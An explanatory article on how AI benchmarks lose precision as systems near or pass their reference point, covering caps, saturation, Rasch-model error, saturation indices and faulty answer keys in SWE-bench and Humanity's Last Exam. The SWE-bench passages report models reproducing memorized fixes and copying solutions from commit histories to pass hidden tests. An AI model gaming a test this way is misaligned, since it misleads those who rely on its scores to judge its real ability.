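# Measuring capability and goal-directedness in systems that exceed a test's reference point

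## What is a reference point, and how can a measure fail above it?

A test's reference point is the performance, answer or behaviour against which it scores a system. Most tests of artificial intelligence use a reference point that people already have, such as a list of correct answers, the scores of people who took the same test, the time a professional needs for the job, or the behaviour of an ideal agent. These tests tend to work well as long as systems fall short of the reference point, because a better system comes closer to it and scores higher. Once a system passes the reference point, the score can stop rising, and in some cases it can fall.

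David Manheim, in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, explains the problem with a chess example. In 1970, researchers want to measure the progress of chess programs. Mac Hack VI, an early program, plays decently and wins some tournaments but cannot compete with grandmasters. The researchers could ask grandmasters to grade each program on whether it found the best move, or at least avoided a blunder. Manheim thinks this method would have worked for decades, with rankings that roughly matched the programs' real strength. It would have failed in the late 1990s. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and by then the moves that grandmasters favoured were not always the moves that won games. A decade later every engine was better than the best humans. Grandmasters grading such an engine would mark it down for strong moves whose merits they could not see, and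 would give a better grade to a weaker program that played like a grandmaster.

Manheim points out that chess programs are ranked by playing one another, rather than against a human standard. Those games show that engines did not pull far ahead of the best grandmasters until about a decade after Deep Blue. A grandmaster playing against them might not have been able to tell a slightly better engine from a vastly better one. Manheim worries about fields that have no such contest. If a system finds cancer on a scan where no human can see it, a test scored against human labels counts the finding as a false alarm. The patient may develop a visible tumour a year later, which would show that the system was right, but Manheim doubts that anyone would go back and check. Both cases are thought experiments, so they show how the error can arise but not how often it does.

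### The basic terms

A measure is any rule that turns what a system does into a number or a rank. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing systems. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design, in which people write the questions, attach the answers they take to be correct, and grade each system by how well its answers match theirs.

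Capability means what a system can do when it tries. Goal-directedness means how far a system's behaviour is organised towards a goal, regardless of how capable it is. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". In the paper's tests, most of the language models could estimate the height of a block reasonably well when that was the whole task, but did much worse when the estimate was one step in a larger job. The models had the capability but did not fully use it. Similarly, a beginner who thinks hard about every chess move is more goal-directed than a bored grandmaster, but will still lose because the grandmaster is more capable.

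Agency is the wider property of acting on the world in pursuit of goals. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) identifies the capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal as the common core of definitions from biology, philosophy and the study of complex systems. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) lists goal-directedness as one of four characteristics that add to a system's agency, along with long-term planning, the directness of the system's impact, and the ability to reach a goal without detailed instructions.

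### What tests use as a reference

The most common reference point is an answer key, which is the answers, labels or hidden checks that a benchmark treats as correct. The key for a multiple-choice exam is a list of letters, while the key for a programming task may be a set of automatic tests that the submitted code has to pass.

Human performance is another reference point, and it depends heavily on which humans are chosen. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes scoring a system by the percentage of people it outperforms in a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities.) In chess, the reference point was the best player alive. Many language benchmarks have used whoever was available. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman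 Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examines a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The test's human baseline of 80% was an average over annotators who were not lexicographers and who saw about a fifth of the test items.

A test can rank tasks by how long they take people to complete. A software problem that takes an engineer eight hours counts as harder than one that takes ten minutes, and a system's result is the length, in human working time, of the longest tasks it can manage.

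In some tests, a person or another AI system acts as a judge, grading a piece of work or picking the better of two. Judges, such as the grandmasters in Manheim's example, can grade work only as well as they understand it.

Finally, a test can compare a system with an ideal agent, which follows the optimal policy. A policy is a rule that gives an agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every situation. The optimal policy has the highest expected score on a stated task, given the actions and information allowed. Researchers who study goal-directedness often use this kind of reference point.

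A test's scale can extend above its reference point. Epoch AI's *rip classic benchmarks* gives the example of optimisation problems, such as making a numerical program run faster. There may be a human result for comparison, but a system that beats it still gets a higher score.

### Saturation, caps and misreading

Saturation is the state in which a test no longer separates strong systems because they score at or near its top. An invented example:

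Two systems take a test of 100 school arithmetic questions, and both score 100. Their scores don't show that one of them can also prove new theorems.

A cap is a scoring rule that gives no further credit above a set level:

A typing test awards one point for each word per minute, up to 60, the speed of an average typist. A system that types 70 words a minute and one that types 7,000 both score 60.

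Misreading means scoring better performance as equal or worse because it departs from the reference:

If two of the ten answers in a test's answer key are wrong, a system that answers every question correctly scores eight, while a system that matches the key, including its two errors, scores ten.

Each of these failures has a different remedy. When a score is capped, the information usually still exists, and the testers can recover it by publishing the raw results. *Generalized Data Distribution Iteration* (2022), for instance, counts the Atari video games, out of 57, on which a program at least equals the human world record. A program that barely beats a record and one that doubles it each add 1 to the count, but anyone with the game scores can see the difference. When a test is saturated, it never collected the information, so the testers need harder tasks to get it. Misreading requires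 a corrected key or a better judge, but the testers may not realise this because a misread system's results look just like a bad system's.

Saturation can also leave small gaps in scores that look like real differences in capability. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) noticed that three leading programs had almost identical scores on the games Atlantis and Video Pinball. All three had survived until the 30-minute time limit and collected about as many points as the time allowed. Their scores differed only by minor variation, so ranking the programs by them would have been close to random.

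Let *q* be the true quality of a piece of work and *s*(*q*) its score. Below the reference point, *s* rises with *q*. Saturation and caps make *s* flat above some level; a cap at *c* gives *s*(*q*) = min(*q*, *c*). If system A is better than system B, they can get equal scores where *s* is flat, but B can score higher only because of noise. Under misreading, *s* can fall as *q* rises, so B can score higher than A even without noise.

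This holds for a single task, but when scores are averaged over many tasks, the ranking of programs can depend on how scores above the reference point are counted. Badia, Piot and colleagues showed this in *Agent57* (2020), which compared game-playing programs on 57 Atari games, using a scale where random play scores 0% and a human baseline scores 100%. MuZero averaged about 5,660% and their own program, Agent57, about 4,770%. When they capped every game at 100%, Agent57 averaged 100% and MuZero about 90%. MuZero had scored over 27,000% on one game and no better than random on another, and the cap removed the surplus but not the failure. I would not call either average wrong. The capped one measures how widely a program reaches the human level, while a few very high scores dominate the uncapped one.

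### True and estimated optima

Nothing can exceed a true optimum. Noughts and crosses is small enough for a computer to work through every possible game, which shows that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw. No future program will do better than that against a perfect opponent. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a reference with the same property. They had a language model move through grids of 7 to 15 squares a side towards a goal, computed the shortest routes with a search algorithm, and recorded the fraction of the model's steps that were optimal. A model that takes only optimal steps scores 100%, and no model can do better.

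The best possible score may also be very close to the human level. In the Atari game Skiing, according to Badia and colleagues, random play scores −17,098, the human baseline is −4,337 and the best possible score is −3,272. On their scale, a perfect run therefore earns about 108%. A reader comparing that with 27,000% on another game might think the Skiing player was weaker, even though no higher Skiing score is possible.

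An optimum is always relative to a stated task. Two programs that never lose at noughts and crosses are both optimal against a perfect opponent, but one may trick careless opponents into losing more often, which would make it better against people.

For most interesting tasks, nobody can compute the optimum, so researchers estimate it, and a system can exceed the estimate. Everitt and colleagues test a model's abilities separately to estimate how well it would do if it made full use of them, then report its actual performance on a scale where 1 means full use. They write that a value above 1 would mean the testers had misjudged the model's capabilities. This error is fairly harmless because everyone can see it. If the testers cut off all values at 1, they would create a cap. If they instead counted every departure from the estimated best action as a mistake, they would create a misreading,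 as the imagined test did when it treated the grandmaster's idea of the best move as the optimum.

The table sets the kinds of reference against the three failures.

| Reference | Saturation | Cap | Misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | Common, once systems match nearly every entry | Only if the rule stops credit at a pass mark | Where the key is wrong or too narrow |
| Average or best human | If the tasks have a top score and systems reach it | If the rule cuts scores off at parity | If the score rewards resemblance to people |
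| Human working time | When the longest tasks become easy | If the testers report nothing above a set length | If the check on the finished work is faulty |
| Judge | When the judge cannot tell good from better | If the grading scale ends at "as good as an expert" | When the judge rejects what they cannot follow |
| True optimum | At the top, where no better performance exists | Has no effect at the optimum | None on the stated task |
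| Estimated optimum | If the tasks leave no room above the estimate | If the rule cuts values off at the estimate | If departures from the estimate count as errors |

### Why people compare machines with humans at all

Despite these problems, one reason to tie a scale to human beings is that people understand the result. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) severely criticize loose "human level" claims, which they say depend on the benchmark and on the sample of people. They still want to keep the comparison because it helps to determine when AI can automate a job and to explain risks to policymakers and the public, who have some intuition of what humans can do.

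Often, too, the question is whether a system has reached parity, meaning performance equal to the reference point. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) scores systems from 0% to 100%, where 100% means matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The scale is not meant to rank systems beyond that level, so it would be unfair to fault it for stopping there. It becomes misleading when someone uses it to compare two systems that have both reached 100%.

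*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) argues that a human frame of reference is necessary, because any measurement of intelligence needs a defined scope and tasks relevant to humans are the only scope we can meaningfully assess at present. This seems to me a good argument for choosing human-relevant tasks, but the scale doesn't have to end at human performance on them. Chess ratings, for example, extend above those of the best human players.

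### What "superhuman" can mean

The word "superhuman" is as ambiguous as the human reference it depends on. Manheim uses it for performance far better than that of the top humans. Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI framework, as summarised in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), has steps at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults and reserves "superhuman" for systems that outperform everyone, by any margin. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, set a still higher bar for superintelligence, which requires a system to be more capable than large organisations of humans. At the low end, Declerck and colleagues describe language systems that were called superhuman for beating the averaged or pooled answers of crowdworkers.

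A reference point depends on the test conditions as well as the people a system is compared with. The forum post *At what point is Ai judged to have “superhuman performance”* distinguishes systems that beat the best humans in normal play from systems that still win when opponents look for their weaknesses. Its author puts chess engines in the second group but has doubts about AlphaStar, a program for the strategy game StarCraft II. AlphaStar beat a top player but, according to the author, loses to tactics designed against it.

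The choice of reference point can greatly change a program's score, as the Atari games show. The usual "human" score for these games is a beginner's, according to Toromanoff and colleagues. On the scale that sets this score at 100%, the median human world record was about 4,400%. Rainbow, a leading program of the time, had a median of roughly 200%, which seems well above human level. With the world records as 100% instead, its median was 4.2%, and it beat the record in two of 58 games.

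## What happens to scores near the top of a benchmark?

A benchmark usually stops separating strong systems well before any of them gets a perfect score. Item response theory, a branch of statistics that exam designers use, explains how this happens. In this theory, the chance of answering each question, or item, correctly depends on the test-taker's ability and the item's difficulty. Its simplest version is the Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch.

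### How a test loses precision

The Rasch model puts ability (*θ*) and difficulty (*b*) on the same scale, and only the difference between them matters. The chance *P* of a correct answer is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*θ* − *b*)))

In the Rasch model, a system whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. If its ability is one unit above the difficulty, the chance is 73%, and at three units above, it is 95%. *The test of basic Mechanics Conceptual Understanding (bMCU)*, a study that applies the model to a physics test, explains that the model assumes all items measure the same ability and separate strong test-takers from weak ones equally sharply.

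An item is most informative when its outcome is uncertain. If a system is almost sure to solve it, a correct answer adds very little to what the testers already knew. In the Rasch model the information from one item is *P*(1 − *P*), which peaks at 0.25 when *P* is 50%. (The more general formula in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) also multiplies by the square of the item's sharpness, which the Rasch model sets to 1.) Adding up the information from all items gives the standard error, the typical size of the error in the ability estimate:

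standard error = 1 / √(sum of *P*(1 − *P*))

Suppose a benchmark has 100 items, all of difficulty 0:

| Ability | Expected score out of 100 | Standard error | Chance of a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0.20 | Practically zero |
| 3 | 95.3 | 0.47 | 0.8% |
| 5 | 99.3 | 1.2 | 51% |
| 7 | 99.9 | 3.3 | 91% |

A system of ability 2 would score about 88, which is 38 points more than a system of ability 0. The same two-unit gap between abilities 5 and 7 changes the score by about half a point, although the system at 5 makes roughly seven times as many mistakes as the one at 7. Measuring an ability of 5 as precisely as the test measures an ability of 0 would take about 3,800 of these items instead of 100.

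Questionnaires for people also become less precise near the top of the scale. *Diagnosing Ceiling Effects and Unstable Nonlinearity in Short Ordinal Scales* looked at a seven-item scale from TIMSS 2023, an international study of schoolchildren. At Grade 8, a median of 26% of children gave the highest answer to all seven items. The standard error was 0.47 for an average child and 2.06 for a child two standard deviations above average.

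### Why a perfect score has no ability estimate

Testers usually estimate ability by finding the value that makes the observed answers most likely. For a score of 99 in the example, that value is 4.6. For a score of 100, the estimate is infinite, because the chance of a perfect score is *P* to the 100th power, which keeps rising with ability, so a higher value always fits better. A system with ability 5 gets a perfect score in about half of its attempts.

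Winsteps' *Extreme scores*, a help page for a program that fits Rasch models, explains that the program leaves out perfect scorers while it estimates everyone else's ability, because a perfect score has no finite ability estimate. It leaves out items that every test-taker solved for the same reason, since their difficulty has no finite estimate.

Testers who need an ability estimate for a perfect score can get one by adding an assumption. *Estimating Rasch Measures for Extreme Scores* (Wright, 1998) lists eight methods. One is to subtract half a point from a perfect score, which turns 100 into 99.5 and gives an ability of 5.3. Subtracting a third of a point instead gives 5.7. Wright argues that people are only given tests roughly suited to them, so the ability of someone with a perfect score probably lies only slightly above the test's range. That is reasonable for a pupil in the right school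 year, but much less safe for a new AI system taking a benchmark written two years earlier, since systems with abilities of 6 and 12 would get the same estimate if both scored 100.

### How many benchmarks are saturated?

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) looks for this loss of precision in practice. It examines 60 text-based benchmarks for language models and records 14 properties of each, including age, size, who wrote the items and whether the test data were public. Most of the benchmarks came from the reports that large AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025.

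They call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems possible. If the top models are indistinguishable but could still score much higher, they call the benchmark stagnated. They leave human performance out of their definition because models can pass the human level and still differ measurably from one another.

Their saturation index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the noise in their scores. For a model with score *s* on a test of *n* items, they take

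SE(*s*) = √(*s*(1 − *s*) / √*n*)

and then calculate

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / √(SE(*s*₁)² + SE(*s*₅)²)

*S* = e^(−*R*²)

The index *S* is close to 1 when the gap between the top models' scores is small compared with the noise, and close to 0 when the gap is large. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. The gap is 1 point and the noise is about 3.4 points, so *R*, the ratio of gap to noise, is 0.30 and *S* is 0.92.

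Akhtar and colleagues count an index of 0.7 or more as high saturation. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 reached that level, including 14 above 0.9. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old.

Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age. Keeping the test data private made no measurable difference, and neither did asking for free-form answers instead of multiple choice. Multilingual benchmarks looked more resistant to saturation than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average, which explains most of the difference.

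### How well do these results hold up?

Some of these findings are much firmer than others. The comparison of answer formats had about 30 benchmarks in each group. The comparison of public and private data had 56 public benchmarks but only four private ones, so it could have missed even a fairly large benefit from secrecy, though it does show that keeping data private does not always prevent saturation. The groups in the authorship comparison differed significantly in age, which Akhtar and colleagues say limits what they can conclude about expert curation. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of problems in AI evaluation, notes that the rise in saturation with age was not statistically significant and warns against treating it as a law.

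Akhtar and colleagues also found that larger tests were less saturated. This follows partly from the formula, in which a larger *n* reduces the noise and so lowers the index. Test designers still have good reason to include more items, because more items make small differences visible.

A more serious problem is that the formula for the noise divides by √*n*, whereas the ordinary standard error divides by *n*. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root because their tests range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and the ordinary formula would give the largest tests very low indices. With the ordinary formula, MATH-500's index falls from 0.92 to about 0.14, which moves it from "very high" saturation to "low". When they made this change across all 60 benchmarks, only 18% stayed in the same one of five categories. The order of the benchmarks was much more stable, with a rank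 correlation of 0.92. It is therefore fairly safe to say that MATH-500 is more saturated than Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level academic questions, but the figure of 29 out of 60 depends on the formula.

The conclusion about MATH-500 still holds even with the ordinary standard error, because the gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models is only 1.4 times the noise, below the 1.96 that statisticians usually require. On Humanity's Last Exam, where the top five models spanned 11.4 points, the same calculation gives a ratio of almost 9.

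The index also leaves out half of the definition, because its formula doesn't check whether scores are near the top. LiveBench, a regularly updated benchmark, had an index of 0.99 while its best models scored about 79%. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, applied the index to different kinds of task and found the same pattern in writing. All but one of the writing benchmarks were highly saturated, most of them with top scores well below the maximum, whereas saturated mathematics benchmarks had nearly perfect top scores. Majumdar argues that no model can reach 100% on writing because good writing depends partly on tastes that the prompt doesn't specify. That may be right, but a weakness shared by the models would produce the same clustering, so the index can't be used to determine which explanation is correct.

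### How quickly recent benchmarks filled up

Akhtar and colleagues took their snapshot in late 2025, and some tests that still looked useful then have since become saturated. They cited ARC-AGI, a series of abstract reasoning puzzles, as an example of an expert-written benchmark that had resisted saturation. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, 2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on the second version. Eighteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to the ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The other scores in the table come from Akhtar and colleagues.

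| Benchmark | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 6.9% (GPT-2, March 2021) | 99.2% (o3, late 2025) |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science questions | 38.8% (GPT-4, November 2023) | 87.7% (Grok 4, late 2025) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (o3, May 2025) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) |

Scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, also rose close to the maximum. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) recalls predicting that models would reach 32% by the end of 2026, which was more optimistic than most forecasts. Models reached 94% by September. Humanity's Last Exam, which was written to be hard for the current generation of models, still clearly separated the leaders in late 2025.

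### Why the old recipe ran out

Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at the research organisation Epoch AI, thinks that a familiar way of making benchmarks has come to an end. In Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), he describes these benchmarks as sets of text-only tasks that human experts can do within several hours, with answers that are easy to grade. GPQA was one of them and lasted unusually long, but by May 2026 Burnham considered it clearly saturated, along with many similar tests in science, mathematics and coding.

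Burnham's solution is to give up at least one part of the recipe. For example, tasks could include pictures. He and his colleagues laid out the labelled parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, gave AI systems the manual and asked in which step each part first appears. The best models got about 40% right, while people seem to finish the task in well under half an hour.

Tasks could also be longer, such as a whole series of strategy games or a large software project. But length alone may not keep a test difficult for long. On one test of how well models keep track of a large amount of text, scores rose from under 40% to 80% with a single new model, Claude Mythos.

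Testers can also accept work that is hard to grade and use the judging systems that professions already have. The official judges of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, for instance, graded AI solutions by the same criteria as human ones. Finally, testers can set problems that no expert has solved, as long as a computer can check the answer.

Burnham admits all of these take more time and money than the old method. He also thinks reasoning tests remain useful because they can help identify why a system fails at a large practical job.

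Models still make some strange mistakes on easy tests. GPT-5.5 Pro regularly failed Burnham's favourite question from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. He calls it something of a trick question, which people also get wrong, and doubts that such cases matter much in practice. But they show a limit of the Rasch model, which puts everything on one scale of ability and so predicts that a system this strong would solve almost every school problem. Some of the remaining failures near the top of a test may be due to peculiar questions rather than a lack of general ability.

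### Do harder items restore the scale?

In the Rasch model, harder questions are enough to restore the lost precision. If the 100 items in the example had difficulty 5 instead of 0, a system of ability 5 would get half of them right, and the standard error would be back at 0.2.

Items that are too hard also make the estimate imprecise. With 100 items of difficulty 10, the same system would solve fewer than one on average, and the standard error would again be 1.2. A test that spreads its items over a wide range of difficulties is safer. Twenty items at each of the difficulties 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 give a standard error between 0.3 and 0.4 for every ability from 0 to 8. This is less precise than a test aimed at exactly the right level, but the test stays useful for much longer as systems improve.

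New items of the same difficulty don't help to separate systems that score near the top of a benchmark. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports this for CORE-Bench, in which an AI agent gets the code and data behind a scientific paper and has to reproduce its results. After systems came close to the top of the hardest version, the researchers repaired or removed faulty tasks and added ten new ones. The best agent scored 100% on the new version, and the next four tied at 97.4%. On another 19 tasks, mostly from fields that the original hadn't covered, the top five were again too close to separate. Both tests were small, however. With 39 tasks, 97.4% means a single failure, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 87% to 99.5%.

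Harder items do restore the scale, but recently they have often done so for only a year or two, and a replacement benchmark has to last long enough to justify building it. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 3% to 95.8% in a year and a half, and by then its makers had already released ARC-AGI-3. In Akhtar and colleagues' sample, 43% of the benchmarks less than two years old were already saturated, not far below the rate for the oldest ones.

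Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that replacements will also become more expensive. In their model, an item is useful only while its difficulty is close to the ability of the best systems, and the cost of writing an item rises ever faster with its difficulty, because fewer and fewer experts can write it. The second part is an assumption. Their data on more than a thousand professionals on the hiring platform micro1 show that expert judgement commands a higher price, which supports the idea that it is scarce but doesn't establish how fast costs rise. AI could also bring the cost down by helping to build tests, a possibility that Burnham and his colleague Tom Adamczewski discuss in Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*

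Replacing tests also leaves gaps in the record of progress. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks from 2019 to 2025, but found scores for only 42% of the model-benchmark pairs. MMLU, an older multiple-choice exam in many subjects, had scores for 77% of the models, while SWE-bench Verified, a newer programming benchmark, had scores for 21%. Developers often stop reporting scores on a test once it is too easy for their models. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no MMLU or MATH-500 scores for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5, although Indian models did best on these tests. It notes that a developer may also leave out a score for strategic reasons. Statistical methods can put old and new tests on a common scale, but only if enough systems have taken both.

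### What a saturated test can still reveal

A test that is saturated for the best systems can still separate others. On the repaired CORE-Bench, GPT-5.4 scored 94.9% with one scaffold (the software that lets a model run commands and use tools) and 51.3% with another. Nadgir and colleagues therefore recommend keeping such tests to compare cost, reliability and scaffolds.

When systems solve the same items, how they solve them may still indicate which is more capable. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested this by treating older benchmarks as if they had saturated. For each half-year, the researchers selected the items that the three strongest earlier models had all solved. They then tried to predict newer models' performance on the remaining, harder items from transcripts of those models' correct solutions to the selected ones.

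The best method had a language model compare two transcripts at a time. On an ability scale like the one in the Rasch example, its average squared error over 16 newer models was 0.26, compared with 1.37 from assuming that every new model was as good as the average earlier one. The comparisons were about as accurate for models well above the strongest earlier one, which is encouraging for tests of systems beyond the reference point.

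The method's estimates were much less accurate, however, for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models first appear in the study among those from early 2025. In mathematics, the method's squared error was 0.24 for the three ordinary models from that period and 6.20 for the five reasoning models, whose ability it underestimated by 2.1 to 3.0 units. Hiding the reasoning text from the judge roughly halved the error, but it was still far higher than for ordinary models.

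## When is a correct answer marked wrong?

Harder questions make a saturated test precise again only if someone can write correct answers to them. Mistakes in the answer key make scores misleading, and how misleading depends on how many mistakes there are and whether the systems make the same ones.

### What a faulty key does to a score

Suppose a test has only yes-or-no questions, its key is wrong on 10% of them, and a system's mistakes are independent of the key's. A system with true accuracy *a* matches the key when both are right, which happens on 0.9*a* of the questions. It also matches when both are wrong, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. Together this gives

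score = 0.9*a* + 0.1(1 − *a*) = 0.1 + 0.8*a*

If the answer key is wrong on 10% of a test's two-choice questions, a system that is right 98% of the time scores 88.4%, and a perfect one scores 90%. That 90% is the test's noise ceiling, the highest score that correct work can earn when the key or the tasks contain errors. If the key is wrong on a fraction *e* of the questions, a system with accuracy *a* scores *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*a*, and the ceiling is 1 − *e*. If the answers are free-form, the score is closer to (1 − *e*)*a*, because independent mistakes by the system and the key rarely match.

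Independent errors shrink the gap between any two systems by a fifth in this example, but on average they leave the better one ahead. The ranking can reverse when a system makes the same mistakes as the key:

| System | Right where the key is right | Repeats the key's errors | True accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | Never | 100% | 90% |
| Strong, with independent errors | 98% | 2% of them | 98% | 88.4% |
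| Weaker, with some shared errors | 95% | Half of them | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| Copies the key | 100% | Always | 90% | 100% |

The two least accurate systems take the top two places. A system might share the key's errors because it saw the key in training, or because the same question misled both the system and the person who wrote the key.

### Hidden tests in programming benchmarks

In SWE-bench Verified, a model gets a report of a bug or missing feature in an open-source Python project and has to change the code. The change counts as correct if it passes hidden tests taken from the project's own fix. OpenAI created this version of SWE-bench in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and keeping 500 that seemed sound.

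OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review of 138 of the 500 tasks, all of which its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they found. They judged 59.4% of the 138 tasks so flawed that even a very capable model or person would find them extremely difficult or impossible. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that the task didn't mention. One task asked for a program to read Python's type hints, but the tests also required a function named `get_annotation`, so a working solution that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functionality beyond what the task described. For example, one task described a single bug, but its tests came from a fix for three.

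About 82 of the 500 tasks are flawed. If correct work always fails on them and the other 418 tasks are sound, the noise ceiling is about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so better models would be able to gain only about 3 of the remaining 19 points.

A model that has memorized the answer key can exceed this ceiling. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorized roughly which version of the software introduced it. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce original fixes or details of the task descriptions from memory. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

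OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. AI agents supervised by a researcher investigated the flagged tasks and found 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and together judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%, which implies a noise ceiling of about 70% if correct work fails on every broken task.

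The best model had already scored 80.3%, above the 70% ceiling, partly because some faults make a task easier. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the engineers most often chose weak tests, which let incomplete fixes pass, as the main fault. Leaving those tasks out of the engineers' 34.1% raises the ceiling to about 75%, still below the top score. Models may also have guessed some of the hidden requirements or found the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. The 70% is therefore a rough estimate of what honest, correct work can score, and a model that scores above it may have gained from the faults.

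A test that accepts all correct work can still accept bad work. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified review 296 AI-written changes as if deciding whether to adopt them. The maintainers would have rejected many that passed the tests, for reasons that could include poor code quality or damage to other parts of the program. The same benchmark can therefore underrate one system and overrate another.

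### How wrong keys got into Humanity's Last Exam

Selecting questions for their difficulty can leave a test with many wrong answers in its key. For *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), nearly 1,000 contributors submitted questions, and the organisers gave each one to several leading models. A question with a free-form answer went forward only if every model failed it. If the contributor's answer was wrong, a model that answered correctly was marked as failing, so the question could still go forward.

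Suppose 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong keys, and models solve 90% of the other 950. Filtering out the questions that models solve removes 855 sound ones and leaves 95, but it keeps all 50 faulty ones. The share of questions with wrong keys rises from 5% to 34%. Similarly, as models improve on any fixed benchmark, faulty questions make up a growing share of those they still fail.

Human reviewers could have caught these errors, but the organisers didn't expect them to verify a solution that would take more than five minutes to check. The organisers later had experts check two samples of 200 questions, and revised the set after the first round. From the second, they estimated that experts disagreed with the answer key on 15.4% of the public questions. A separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions found a disagreement rate of about 18%, or 25% if one dissenting expert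 was enough to count. FutureHouse, a research organisation, had estimated that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were wrong.

*Humanity's Last Exam* defends the lower figures by arguing that a single reviewer may not know enough to judge an answer. In several cases, one reviewer knew of something essential, such as a decades-old paper, that the others had missed. The point is fair and applies to every audit in this section, because an auditor who knows less than a question's writer can mistake a correct key for a wrong one.

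In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions with outside experts, AI models and their own reviewers. They accepted 668 as published, revised 1,143 and left 689 unresolved. Some revisions changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect the score, so the 73% of questions that were revised or left unresolved did not all have wrong answer keys.

On the text-only questions whose wording or answer was changed, GPT-5.2 rose from 14.4% to 52.5% after the changes, which moved it from third place to first. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 20.0% to 50.2%, and Gemini 3 Pro from 19.0% to 48.9%. On the full set of text-only questions, every model gained about 8 to 12 points and the ranking stayed the same.

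The revised keys may favour the models. Zhai and colleagues used models' answers to find doubtful questions and to suggest and check repairs, although experts made the final decisions. A mistake shared by several models could have influenced a revised key.

### Who was wrong when the grader rejected an answer?

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, separated errors in the benchmarks from errors in grading. On four physics benchmarks, they collected 250 questions on which the original grader had rejected GPT-5.6-Sol's answers. Physics PhD students then decided whether the fault lay with the question or its key, with the grader, or with the model:

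| Benchmark | Rejected | Question or key at fault | Grader at fault | Model at fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |

Many of the grading errors were trivial. In a PHYBench problem about the tension in a rope, the model's answer was *P*/(3√6) and the answer key gave √6*P*/18. The two are equal, but the grading program compared how the expressions were written and gave no credit.

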